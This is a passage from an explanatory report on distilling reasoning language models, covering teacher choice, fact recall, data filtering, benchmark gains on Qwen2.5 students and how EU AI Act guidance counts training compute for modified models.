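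Someone with a strong teacher can therefore still use it to improve a small base despite the capacity gap, by prompting it for simpler solutions or by also using a weaker model. But because of the gap, a student's result with the strongest available teacher can understate what the base could learn from a better-matched one.

### Weak teachers and over-trained ones

Lu and Liu (2026), in *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, tested the match between teacher and student more directly. They pretrained 24 teachers, in four sizes and on six amounts of text, and used each to help train a 1.7-billion-parameter student from scratch on 50 billion tokens. The student learned partly from the real next token and partly from the teacher's probabilities, in whatever mixture worked best for that teacher. The table gives the relative improvement in average accuracy on 15 benchmarks, compared with training without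 a teacher:

| Teacher's parameters | Teacher trained on 30 billion tokens | 100 billion | 300 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 billion | +1.3% | +0.7% | +1.5% |
| 1.7 billion | +1.4% | +1.9% | +4.3% |
| 3.8 billion | +2.6% | +3.3% | +3.5% |
| 8.0 billion | +4.3% | +3.2% | +2.8% |

Even the 0.7-billion-parameter teacher trained on 30 billion tokens helped, although it was smaller than the student and was trained on less data. Training the 8-billion-parameter teacher for longer made it a better model but a less useful teacher. Among the teachers trained on 300 billion tokens, the one the same size as the student worked best.

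All of these effects are small. The student's accuracy without a teacher was about 40%, so a 4.3% relative gain is less than two percentage points. Lu and Liu also used the test results to pick the best of six mixtures for each teacher, which tends to inflate small gains, though they report the same pattern with a single mixture for all the evaluations. Weak teachers helped larger students less. With every model trained on 50 billion tokens, the 0.7-billion-parameter teacher raised a 3.8-billion-parameter student's accuracy by 0.3% and lowered an 8-billion-parameter student's by 0.3%.

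The study partly contradicts the Apple law. Lu and Liu also found that the teacher's loss predicted the student's improvement on text like the training data, whatever the teacher's size. But it didn't predict improvement on other kinds of text or on the benchmarks, and some teachers with a higher loss produced better students. Assessors care more about abilities than loss, so a teacher's loss, or the compute behind it, is an unreliable measure of how much the teacher can add to a given base.

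### What the 2023 imitation study got right

Before R1, researchers had tried to copy a stronger model cheaply and concluded that the base was the main obstacle. In early 2023, several groups fine-tuned open models on ChatGPT's answers, and some reported near parity with it. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) tested these reports by fine-tuning bases of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens, mostly conversations that users had posted online.

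Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best imitation model's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. But on benchmarks of knowledge, coding and problem solving, the imitation models were no better than their base models and sometimes worse. They had mainly picked up ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the untuned LLaMA model did the same 13% of the time and the imitation model 81%. Even when its answers were wrong, the imitation model sounded as authoritative as ChatGPT.

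Gudibande and colleagues also tried a narrower dataset, with 6,000 short factual questions and answers that ChatGPT wrote in the manner of Natural Questions, a test of general knowledge. The scores on that test were:

| Base | Before | After broad conversations | After targeted questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| LLaMA 13B | 20 | 15 | 27 |

ChatGPT scored 31. The targeted data closed about a third of the gap to that score for the 7B model and nearly two thirds for the 13B model. Such a small set of questions can't have contained many of the test's answers, so the data probably helped the models produce facts they had already learned.

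Gudibande and colleagues concluded that developers of open models should build better bases instead of imitating proprietary systems. They thought it unreasonable to expect a small amount of imitation data, perhaps a thousandth of the pretraining data, to close the large gap between the two. This has turned out to be wrong for mathematics and code. DeepSeek's dataset for distilling R1 was about 1/4,000 the size of Qwen2.5's pretraining data, and it brought the 32B student within a few points of R1.

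The bases were much better by then, and the teacher's text contained long reasoning that ChatGPT's answers had lacked. DeepSeek's data also focused mainly on mathematics and code, which made up most of the students' tests. The 2023 study had already found that targeted imitation worked much better than broad imitation, so R1's results contradict its main conclusion more than its data. The study's advice about bases has also held up, since the six students' scores closely follow their pretraining compute. R1's students don't show that a small dataset can transfer a teacher's general knowledge.

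### Facts transfer less well than reasoning

DeepSeek didn't report fact-recall scores for its students. A teacher can't pass on facts it lacks, and R1, despite its 671 billion parameters, correctly answered only 30.1% of the questions in SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts. DeepSeek-V3 scored 24.9%.

R1 could have gained its five-point lead over V3 without learning new facts. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) compared the same models with reasoning on and off, and found that reasoning let them recall facts they otherwise couldn't produce. Reasoning helped as much on simple questions as on ones that need several steps. Most of the gain came from first recalling related facts, which made the right answer easier to reach. A student that learns to reason at length could therefore do better on a knowledge test without gaining new knowledge, and an assessor could mistake the improvement for knowledge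 transferred from the teacher.

He, Yen and colleagues (2026) compare learning to reason with learning facts most directly, in *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall*. They trained 1-billion-parameter students both to predict the real next token and to match a teacher's probabilities. When a student started from random weights, moderate distillation improved both reasoning and factual recall. When a student had already trained on 4 trillion tokens, distillation still improved reasoning, but no distillation setting matched ordinary training on factual recall.

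He et al. trace this to the teacher's confidence. A teacher is usually sure of the next step in a calculation and much less sure of an obscure name or date. Early in pretraining, students learn the facts that teachers are sure of. By the end, the student had learned 67% of the fifth of facts on which the teacher was most confident and 5% of the fifth on which it was least confident. The teacher therefore gives the weakest guidance on the facts the student still has to learn.

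The training target shows how this slows learning. If the real token and the teacher's probabilities have equal weight, the target probability for the correct token is

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (teacher's probability for that token)

When the teacher assigns a step 90% probability, the target is 0.95, nearly the same as in ordinary training. For a fact it assigns 4%, the target is 0.52, so a student that starts near zero gets only about half the usual push towards the right answer. This is close to what He and colleagues measured for the hardest facts.

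Using the teacher only on tokens where it was confident, and the real text everywhere else, reduced the problem. With a 7-billion-parameter teacher, the student's reasoning score was 71% higher than with ordinary training, and its factual recall was only one percentage point lower, a gap that closed after later fine-tuning. But the student learned the facts from the real text, and the teacher mostly helped with reasoning.

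Fine-tuning on new facts can also make a model hallucinate more, meaning that it presents more false statements as fact. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, a 2024 study of question answering without reference material, found that models learned unfamiliar facts much more slowly than facts consistent with what they already knew, and hallucinated more as they learned the unfamiliar ones. Later work reviewed in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) suggests one reason is that a model that has learned a new fact becomes more likely to give the same answer in unrelated contexts.

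*Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) compared four models distilled from R1 with standard instruction-tuned models of the same size and found much higher hallucination rates on three benchmarks. Distillation may not account for all of the difference, because the two smallest Qwen students started from mathematics bases and would probably have been weaker on general facts anyway. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (2025) also found more hallucination on factual questions in models distilled without further RL.

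### Bases that never saw the material

Assessors use the compute-ratio test partly to judge dangerous capabilities, some of which depend on specialised knowledge. If a developer removes material containing that knowledge from the pretraining data, the base has no hidden knowledge for fine-tuning to bring out. The question is then how much of the missing knowledge can be restored by later training.

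In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained several 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens, some with text on hazardous areas of biology filtered out. They tested the models' knowledge of the subject with harmless proxy questions. Filtering greatly reduced this knowledge without noticeably harming the models' other abilities. The filtered models also resisted further training on up to about 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as safeguards added after pretraining could withstand.

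Those 300 million tokens are about 0.05% of the pretraining data, close to the share that DeepSeek used to distil R1 into Qwen2.5-32B. At nearly the same compute ratio, DeepSeek's fine-tune produced a model close to its teacher in competition mathematics, while the fine-tune of the filtered models restored little of the missing knowledge. This isn't a controlled comparison, because the experiments differ in almost every other way, including model size and the kind of text. But the results fit the distinction between eliciting and teaching, since Qwen2.5-32B had already seen a great deal of mathematics and the filtered models had seen little of the missing subject.

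O'Brien and colleagues don't treat filtering as a complete safeguard. They say that 300 million tokens is not a large amount in absolute terms, and that a filtered model can still use information someone gives it in the prompt. They trained on existing documents, so their result doesn't set a limit for every kind of training data.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) studied how the effect of filtering changes with scale, using medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for harmful knowledge. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the compute. This gap grew with model size. But the later training needed to catch up with an unfiltered model, as a share of pretraining compute, fell as the models grew. If that trend continues, a limit on later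 training, set as a percentage of pretraining compute, that seems safe for a small filtered model would be too high for a large one.

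## Does a released base keep improving as better teachers appear?

DeepSeek distilled one teacher into six bases. Testing whether a base keeps improving after its release requires keeping the base the same while the teachers and data change. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 series, released in September 2024, allows a rough version of this comparison. Between January and July 2025, the AIME 2025 scores of successive 7-billion-parameter students from the series rose from 38% to 78%.

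Newer teachers were only part of the reason that results from a released base kept improving. Developers also used many more examples and chose training problems more carefully. In several controlled tests, the strongest teacher produced one of the weaker students.

### Three students from one family

*Data Recipes for Reasoning Models* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenThinker3-7B, a student from the OpenThoughts project, which publishes training data for reasoning models. The model card *OpenReasoning Nemotron 7B* describes a student that NVIDIA released a month after OpenThinker3-7B. Guha and colleagues ran the tests for the first three rows of the table, and NVIDIA ran those for the last.

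| Model | Released | Exact base | Teacher | Samples | AIME 2025 | HMMT February 2025 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | September 2024 | – | None | – | 8.0 | 2.0 | 24.6 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | January 2025 | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | R1 checkpoint | 800,000 | 38.0 | 25.0 | 33.2 |
| OpenThinker3-7B | June 2025 | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | QwQ-32B | 1.2 million | 53.3 | 42.7 | 53.7 |
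| OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B | July 2025 | Qwen2.5-7B | DeepSeek-R1-0528 (an update of R1) | 5 million | 78.2 | 63.5 | 61.1 |

The three students started from three different versions of the 7B model. DeepSeek's student started from a version with extra mathematics training, so the different bases probably don't explain why the later students beat it at mathematics.

The science scores are less reliable. Guha and colleagues report a gain of 20.5 points over DeepSeek's student on GPQA Diamond. They measured that student at 33.2%, but DeepSeek had reported 49.1%, which would reduce the gain to less than 5 points.

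At 14 and 32 billion parameters, DeepSeek and NVIDIA used the same bases, which makes for a cleaner comparison:

| Student's size | AIME 2024: DeepSeek, January 2025 | AIME 2024: NVIDIA, July 2025 | GPQA: DeepSeek | GPQA: NVIDIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 55.5 | 33.8 | 31.6 |
| 7 billion | 55.5 | 84.7 | 49.1 | 61.1 |
| 14 billion | 69.7 | 87.8 | 59.1 | 71.6 |
| 32 billion | 72.6 | 89.2 | 62.1 | 73.1 |

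The best AIME 2024 score in this table for a model built on Qwen2.5-32B rose by 16.6 points in six months. By July, NVIDIA's student had passed the finished R1, which scored 79.8%, so R1's score was not the most this base could reach. An assessor who fine-tuned Qwen2.5 on its release day would have missed these results, because R1 didn't exist yet.

The smallest student is the exception, because its GPQA score didn't improve, although its AIME score nearly doubled, matching the January score of DeepSeek's 7B student. This fits earlier evidence that a small base limits knowledge more than reasoning. NVIDIA also let its models write up to 64,000 tokens per answer, which may account for some of the gains elsewhere.

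Fine-tuning took more compute each time, too. The compute ratio for DeepSeek's Qwen students was at most 0.07%. NVIDIA doesn't give an average length for its 5 million responses. The FLOP figures that Thinking Machines Lab published for OpenThoughts-3 imply about 20,000 tokens per example. At that length, one pass through NVIDIA's data would be

(5 × 10⁶ × 20,000) / (18 × 10¹²) ≈ 0.6%

If every response had run to the full 64,000 tokens, one pass would have been 1.8% and five passes about 9%. So NVIDIA probably used at least several times as much student-side compute as DeepSeek, but stayed below the 15% threshold.

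### How much did the teacher matter?

OpenThinker3's teacher, QwQ-32B, is much smaller than R1 and weaker on average. Guha and colleagues chose it after more than 1,000 experiments that each changed one step of the data recipe. The experiments usually fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 31,600 examples. Switching from R1 to QwQ-32B raised the student's average score by 1.9 points with code questions and 2.6 with mathematics questions. Yet R1 itself scored 8 points higher than QwQ-32B on GPQA Diamond and 23 points higher on JEEBench, a set of problems from Indian engineering entrance exams.

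The questions mattered more. When R1 wrote all the answers, the best source of coding questions led to an average score 17.2 points higher than the worst. Keeping only the harder questions added about 4 points in mathematics and 6 in code. Filtering out answers that looked wrong didn't significantly improve scores, so Guha and colleagues kept all the teacher's answers, usually 16 per question.

These results suggest that changing the teacher explains only a small part of OpenThinker3's 12.4-point average lead over DeepSeek's 7B student. Dataset size alone doesn't explain much either. When Guha and colleagues fine-tuned the same base on another public dataset, with 1.4 million examples, it scored 28.7% on AIME 2025, little more than half of OpenThinker3's score.

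*Efficient Reasoning on the Edge* (2026) reports a similar effect across model sizes. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 student trained on the OpenThoughts3 data did at least as well as a 7-billion-parameter one trained on Mixture-of-Thoughts, another public dataset.

Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?*, isolated the teacher more carefully. They had 11 models solve the same 5,000 mathematics problems and trained a separate student on each set of solutions, with three independent sets per teacher. The scores below are averages over four mathematics benchmarks, for seven of the teachers:

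| Teacher | Teacher's own score | Qwen2.5-7B student | Qwen3-14B student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 82.5 | 52.0 | 74.6 |
| QwQ-32B | 85.2 | 52.0 | 77.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 92.3 | 50.0 | 77.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 91.1 | 47.3 | 77.1 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 91.2 | 45.0 | 71.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 88.3 | 40.7 | 66.7 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus | 72.7 | 35.2 | 54.1 |

Across all 11 teachers, the teacher's own score accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in the Qwen2.5-7B student's score. The relationship disappears when Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus is excluded. An 8-billion-parameter teacher did nearly 5 points better than R1, which has more than 80 times as many parameters.

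Yang and colleagues think a good solution has to be new to the student without being foreign to it. They measure this with two numbers for each token the teacher wrote. One is the token's rank among the student's own guesses, and the other is its surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability the student gave it. They add up each over the whole solution and divide:

rank-surprisal ratio = (sum of ranks) / (sum of surprisals)

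If the student gives a token a 10% chance and ranks it second, the token's surprisal is 2.3 (using natural logarithms) and its ratio of rank to surprisal is 2/2.3, or about 0.9. A token with a 0.1% chance that ranks fiftieth has a surprisal of 6.9 and a ratio of about 7. Low ratios are better because the student wouldn't usually have written the token but ranked it near the top. Across five students, this measure averaged a rank correlation of 0.86 with the results of training, far higher than the teacher's strength would have for the 7B student.

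The same experiment shows how quickly newer bases overtake an old one. Trained on QwQ-32B's solutions, Qwen3-4B reached 61.2, compared with 52.0 for the larger but older Qwen2.5-7B. Qwen2.5-7B may keep improving as its teachers and data improve, but anyone free to choose a base would probably start from a newer one.

A stronger model is not always a better teacher in pretraining either. Mistral's *Ministral 3* (2026) reports that a 14-billion-parameter student learned more from Mistral Small 3.1 than from the much stronger Mistral Medium 3, another example of the capacity gap.

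Teachers from late 2026 don't escape the problem. Ma (2026), in *Proximity over Strength in On-Policy Distillation*, used on-policy distillation to train Qwen3.5-9B on programming problems, then tested it on 172 others, marked out of 100 with partial credit. The student started at 7.1. Its teachers were two stronger Qwen models and a copy of the student that had been through RL:

| Teacher | Teacher's own score | Student's score after distillation |
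|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 35.0 | 3.1 and 3.4 (two runs) |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 30.4 | 3.7 and 3.7 (two runs) |
| The student's own copy after RL | 14.7 | 13.6 (average of three runs) |

Under the two stronger teachers, the student soon stopped reasoning at length. Its median token use per problem fell from 57,000 before training to between 1,400 and 3,800 afterwards. Ordinary fine-tuning on solutions by Kimi K3, one of the best open models of 2026, left the student at 0.33.

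The failures depend partly on the recipe. When Ma first fine-tuned the student on Flash's solutions and then had Flash score the student's attempts, the final scores were between 6.8 and 8.9, so this recipe did no clear harm. But the only teacher that produced a large improvement had to be made from the student itself through RL. That RL took an estimated 1,243 GPU hours, and the distillation took about 57.

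These experiments add to the earlier evidence that a teacher's score, or the compute behind it, is a poor predictor of how much a student will gain. But none of them shows that teacher strength is irrelevant. NVIDIA got the best scores in the Qwen2.5 comparison using an updated R1, and its model card includes no comparison with a weaker teacher on the same questions.

### Students that repair software

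In agentic distillation, a student model learns to predict a teacher's actions from recordings of the teacher working through tasks. For software tasks, a recording typically includes the files the teacher opened, the commands it ran, their output and the changes it made. The most common benchmark is SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 real problems from Python projects and requires a model's fix to pass the project's tests.

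Qwen2.5-Coder, the programming branch of the same 2024 family, has had a long series of such students. Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *From SWE-ZERO to SWE-HERO*, compare their own with earlier ones, and *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (2026) confirms the bases of the three earlier 32B models:

| Student | Year | 7 billion parameters | 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Gym | 2024 | 10.6 | 20.6 |
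| R2E-Gym | 2025 | 19.0 | 34.4 |
| SWE-Mirror-LM | 2025 | 22.8 | 52.2 |
| SWE-Hero | 2026 | 52.7 | 62.2 |

The 7-billion-parameter student from 2026 did better than every earlier 32-billion-parameter student. The software that lets a model read files and run commands also changed between some of these projects, so the teacher and data don't account for all of the improvement.

SWE-Hero's teacher was Qwen3-Coder-480B, an open-weight model that scores 69.6% on the test. Ludwig and colleagues first trained the student on 300,000 recordings in which the teacher could read and edit code but not run it, so they didn't have to build a working copy of every project. They then trained it on 13,200 recordings in which the teacher could run the code. The first stage alone raised the 7B student's score to 46.8%.

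The teacher generated more than a million recordings for the first stage. Filters removed about 40% of them, mostly because the teacher had tried to run code anyway or had made other procedural errors. Ludwig and colleagues then kept two per task. The teacher therefore generated over three recordings for every one used to train the student.

Much of the cost of this kind of data goes into building the tasks. In *daVinci-Env*, Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026) spent about $891,000 on 45,320 software environments where a program can check a repair. They spent another $576,000 on sampling attempts and selecting tasks of suitable difficulty, which left about 13,000 recorded attempts. Fine-tuning on these took Qwen2.5-32B to 62.4% and Qwen2.5-72B to 66.0%. Scores rose steadily each time the data was multiplied, with no sign of levelling off. A compute ratio leaves out the full $1.47 million, and most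 of that isn't part of the teacher's training either.

Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenThoughts-Agent*, tested the choice of teacher for agentic tasks. They took 10,000 recordings from each of five models and trained a separate copy of Qwen3-8B on each set:

| Teacher | SWE-bench Verified (100 tasks) | OpenThoughts-TBLite | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 28.0 | 17.9 | 8.6 |
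| Kimi K2.5 | 33.3 | 14.2 | 8.2 |
| GLM-5 | 33.0 | 14.3 | 7.5 |
| GLM-4.6 | 26.0 | 17.0 | 6.4 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 21.7 | 10.4 | 3.8 |

The last two columns cover tests of general command-line work. GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI's coding model, was itself the strongest of the five on these benchmarks but the worst teacher on all three. Raoof and colleagues rank GLM-4.7 first because they weight the benchmarks equally after adjusting for their spread. Kimi K2.5 is slightly ahead on a plain average.

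As in mathematics, the choice of tasks made a bigger difference. Across 95 ways of finding or generating tasks, the student's score on the SWE-bench sample ranged from 0% to 32%.

Raoof and colleagues also found that collecting more of the teacher's attempts at the same tasks brought no reliable improvement between 31,600 and 100,000 recordings. Results improved again when they had a model rewrite a set of 997 tasks into more than 21,000 variants. Their final student, built on Qwen3-32B with GLM-4.7 as the teacher, scored 54.0% on the full SWE-bench Verified, up from 29.1% for the base.

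### Is distillation adding less?

The machine-learning researcher Nathan Lambert (2026) thinks so in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*. In his account, leading developers use a teacher's text mainly in an early fine-tuning stage, often with around a million prompts, followed by a long process of filtering, more fine-tuning and extensive RL. Because developers have scaled up RL, the early stage now contributes less of the final performance. He adds that the OpenThoughts and Olmo projects have had great difficulty updating their recipes to use the strongest models as teachers.

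*Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, is more favourable to distillation. It examines whether developers with a tenth of the leading companies' compute can keep up with them. Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation shrinks such a gap severalfold but doesn't close it. The compute savings could be far larger for mathematics alone. On the MATH benchmark, models distilled from R1 matched models pretrained with orders of magnitude more compute, but on GPQA Diamond they matched models pretrained with only several times more.

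Epoch AI relies on rougher comparisons to assess broader ability. Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only one part of its training. Human voters preferred GPT-5 to the smaller GPT-5-mini only 56% of the time, though mini models often do worse on knowledge recall. Epoch AI warns that developers may have tuned distilled models to particular benchmarks, and that distillation can't replace the RL needed for a wide range of tasks.

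The two assessments conflict less than they seem to. Lambert describes the share that distillation contributes to a large developer's finished model, which can fall even if the absolute gain from distillation stays the same or grows. Somebody with a released base and a small budget can't run the RL he describes, but can fine-tune on text from an open model already trained with it. The more RL goes into teachers, the more compute may lie behind each token such a student learns from.

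Lambert also says a teacher's text is probably still very useful when a model moves into a field it doesn't yet handle well. His example is CritPt, a physics benchmark on which American companies are far ahead. Epoch AI likewise expects much bigger savings for narrow abilities than for broad ones. Neither was writing about misuse, but an assessor worried about one dangerous skill should give this case more weight than the average over many benchmarks.

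### Who can get a teacher's outputs?

Access to the teachers was seldom an obstacle for the students above. R1, QwQ-32B, Qwen3-Coder-480B, GLM-4.7 and Kimi K2.5 all have open weights, so anyone with enough hardware can run them and save their outputs. Often this is unnecessary because the training data is already public. NVIDIA has released the mathematics, code and science data behind its student, and its licence for the model allows commercial use. The OpenThoughts teams have also released their datasets, and Ludwig and colleagues say they will release all of theirs. Datasets, like model weights, stay available once people have downloaded them.

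Disputes arise over distillation from closed models with paid access. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict customers from using outputs to build competing models, although distillation is common and not in itself illegal. In February 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on the outputs of its Claude models.

How much they gained is hard to judge from outside. According to Epoch AI, MiniMax may have obtained as much as 100 billion tokens. That would be enough to improve a model meaningfully and about 23 times the size of DeepSeek's dataset for R1's students, but only 0.6% of the number of tokens used to pretrain Qwen2.5. Lambert thinks DeepSeek's use of Claude in an RL-related pipeline involved too few samples to have a substantial effect.

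Three US security agencies later made a broader accusation. According to The Next Web (2026), in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...*, they said six companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, had carried out "industrial-scale" distillation of American models. Two months later, Reuters (2026), in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...*, reported that an unnamed US official said Washington sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Chinese officials had reportedly defended distillation in July as a standard technique.

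The official's view is hard to reconcile with the controlled tests, in which the strongest model was often a poor teacher. But those tests used small students and one or two stages of training, and a large developer has more ways to use a strong model's text. Timing is another limit, and Lambert argues that Anthropic's Fable 5 came too late to have influenced Kimi K3 or GLM-5.2, though it could help their successors.

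Closed developers can withhold a model, or sell its answers and hide its reasoning. Hiding the reasoning probably makes copying much harder. Lambert expects text without the reasoning to be very hard to train on, and in the earlier experiment with damaged solutions, a student trained only on the final write-ups ended up worse than before. Withholding should work best in fields where closed models are well ahead, because no open model can yet supply equally good solutions there.

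Withholding a closed model's outputs matters much less once an open teacher is good enough. In the test by Raoof and colleagues, all four open-weight teachers produced better students than GPT-5.3-Codex did, so those students would have been no worse without access to OpenAI's model. Epoch AI finds that open models have trailed the best closed ones by a roughly constant amount of time. If that continues, withholding may delay new skills in older bases by about that long, or longer if open developers have been relying on closed models' outputs to keep up.

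## What do laws and official guidance count as training compute?

DeepSeek's 32B student was distilled from a teacher whose pretraining took about as much compute as the pretraining of the student's own base model. European Union guidance and California's law on advanced models would both leave out the teacher's compute, since they mostly count the operations that went into a model's own weights. A bill that New York's legislature passed in 2025 named distillation, but only for students that cost more than $5 million to train.

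### The EU's one-third rule

The EU's AI Act places legal duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, roughly whoever develops it and puts it on the European market. The Act doesn't specify when someone who fine-tunes another company's model becomes the provider of the result, but the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) do. The guidelines aren't binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

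Two compute thresholds determine which duties apply. The Commission normally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or generate images or video from text. Above 10²⁵ FLOP, the Act presumes that a model matches the most advanced ones and so poses "systemic risk". Its provider must also evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold as posing systemic risk.

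In section 3.2, the European Commission deals with "downstream modifiers", people or companies who change a model independently of its original provider. A modifier becomes a provider only if the change makes a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indicative criterion for this, the Commission uses compute:

compute used for the modification > ⅓ × training compute of the original model

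If the modifier doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, a fixed number applies instead. That number is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP (about 3.3 × 10²⁴) if the base model has systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ FLOP (about 3.3 × 10²²) if it doesn't.

For a base as large as Qwen2.5-32B, the fallback threshold is much stricter than the ordinary one, which is a third of the model's pretraining compute. That third is about 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 35 times the fallback. If NVIDIA's 5 million samples averaged 20,000 tokens, training a 32B model on them for two passes would take about 3.8 × 10²² FLOP, which exceeds the fallback. But the fallback doesn't apply here, because the Qwen team has published its token count and anyone can estimate the original compute from it.

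The Commission expects a modification that uses more than a third of the original model's training compute to involve a lot of new data and to change the model enough that regulators and other companies need new documentation. If the original model is classed as having systemic risk, the Commission also thinks its provider couldn't reasonably have foreseen the change in risk. It made the threshold relative because training a larger model on the same data takes more compute, so a fixed number would treat large and small models differently. This reasoning is based on the amount of data, regardless of who or what wrote it.

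A student like DeepSeek's might still qualify as a significant change in capabilities if we go only by the wording of the guidelines. Hu and colleagues measured its base model at 16.8% on AIME 2024, and the student scored 72.6%. The European Commission's *General FAQ* makes that reading hard to support, because it says modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances" and specifies the one-third threshold as the circumstance. It presents the high threshold as a way to spare most developers a regulatory burden.

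The Commission admits that few current modifications may meet the criterion, which it calls primarily forward-looking. The AI Office enforces these rules for the Commission. In an article about an earlier draft, the law firm Pinsent Masons' Out-Law News reported that the office knew of no modification that would reach a third of 10²⁵ FLOP.

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026, mainly to postpone rules for high-risk systems. None of the changes listed in Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) affects how providers count compute. Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the 10²⁵ figure, but that the Commission hadn't committed to doing so. Any update would also change the systemic-risk fallback, which is defined as a third of that figure. Enforcement has begun, with the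 AI Office sending its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

### What goes into the count

The annex to the guidelines defines training compute in two ways. For an ordinary general-purpose model, only compute that directly contributes to updating its parameters counts. A broader "cumulative" count applies to models with systemic risk and to assessing whether a model has become one. It generally covers all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. The Act's preamble mentions synthetic data generation as part of this broader count, alongside pretraining and fine-tuning.

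The European Commission then goes through particular cases:

| Compute used for | In the cumulative count? | Commission's stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| Updating the model's parameters | Yes | Follows from the general rule |
| Generating synthetic data that isn't public, including discarded data | Yes | Selecting the best samples required generating all of them |
| Training weights that the model inherits, by merging models or as a starting point | Yes | None |
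| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No | It may be indistinguishable from other public data |
| Training the parent model used in distillation | No | None |
| Training auxiliary models, such as those that score answers during RL | No | None |
| Evaluation and safety testing | No | It doesn't improve capabilities |
| Exploratory research and failed data experiments | No | It helps only through what people learn from it |
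| Repeating calculations to save memory | No | None |

The rule on discarded data can greatly increase the generation compute that counts. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, all 100 count. R1's checkpoint probably generated nearly eight tokens for every one that DeepSeek kept, so the rule would multiply the counted generation compute by nearly eight.

Leaving out the teacher's training compute is hard to reconcile with the general rule, since R1's training clearly contributed to its students' capabilities. A model's training compute counts if the student starts from its weights but not if the student trains on its outputs, so Qwen2.5-32B's pretraining would go into the student's cumulative total and V3's would not. One practical reason might be that a student's developer often can't find out how much compute went into training somebody else's teacher. But a developer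 who modifies a model can have the same problem with the base model, and the Commission supplied a fallback figure for that case.

On-policy distillation is hard to classify under the narrower definition, because the teacher's scores are used directly in the update. The scoring looks like compute "directly contributing to parameter updates", unlike writing a dataset months earlier, but the guidelines don't make clear whether it counts. In Thinking Machines Lab's experiment, including the teacher's scoring would have doubled the total, though both totals were tiny compared with pretraining.

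The Commission accepts estimates within 30% of the true figure. It also counts all operations equally, whatever their numerical precision, so a developer can't lower its total by switching from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic.

Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) had recommended a similar approach in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre. By default, they would count compute that directly contributes to parameter updates, and they would exclude specific items under clear criteria. But they warn that the link between pretraining compute and capability has weakened, partly because developers now train on synthetic data from other models. They think compute thresholds work best for picking out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. Another study in the series proposes classifying modified models by how their behaviour has changed, which would be a more direct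 test of a distilled student than its compute.

### The 32B student under these rules

DeepSeek released its students before the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began, so applying the rules to them is only an exercise. It is a useful one because most of the numbers are known. DeepSeek counts as a downstream modifier of Qwen2.5-32B, and the line it would have to cross is

(3.5 × 10²⁴) / 3 ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP

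The first two rows below treat the base model as an ordinary general-purpose model, because its training compute is below the 10²⁵ threshold. The last two rows suppose that the Commission had designated it as posing systemic risk.

| Base | Training data | What counts | FLOP | Share of the base's pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Private | Training the student | 1.7–2.5 × 10²¹ | 0.05–0.07% |
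| Ordinary | Published first | Training the student | 1.7–2.5 × 10²¹ | 0.05–0.07% |
| Systemic risk | Private | Training the student and generating the data | 4.2–5.0 × 10²¹ | 0.12–0.14% |
| Systemic risk | Published first | Training the student | 1.7–2.5 × 10²¹ | 0.05–0.07% |

Publishing the data doesn't change the total for an ordinary base, because the narrower definition already excludes generation compute. For a systemic-risk base, publishing removes at least half of the total. Even the highest figure in the table would have to grow about 230 times to reach the one-third threshold. The estimate of generation compute is rough, but even if the GPUs had run at their theoretical peak, generation would have used only about 1% as much compute as the base's pretraining.

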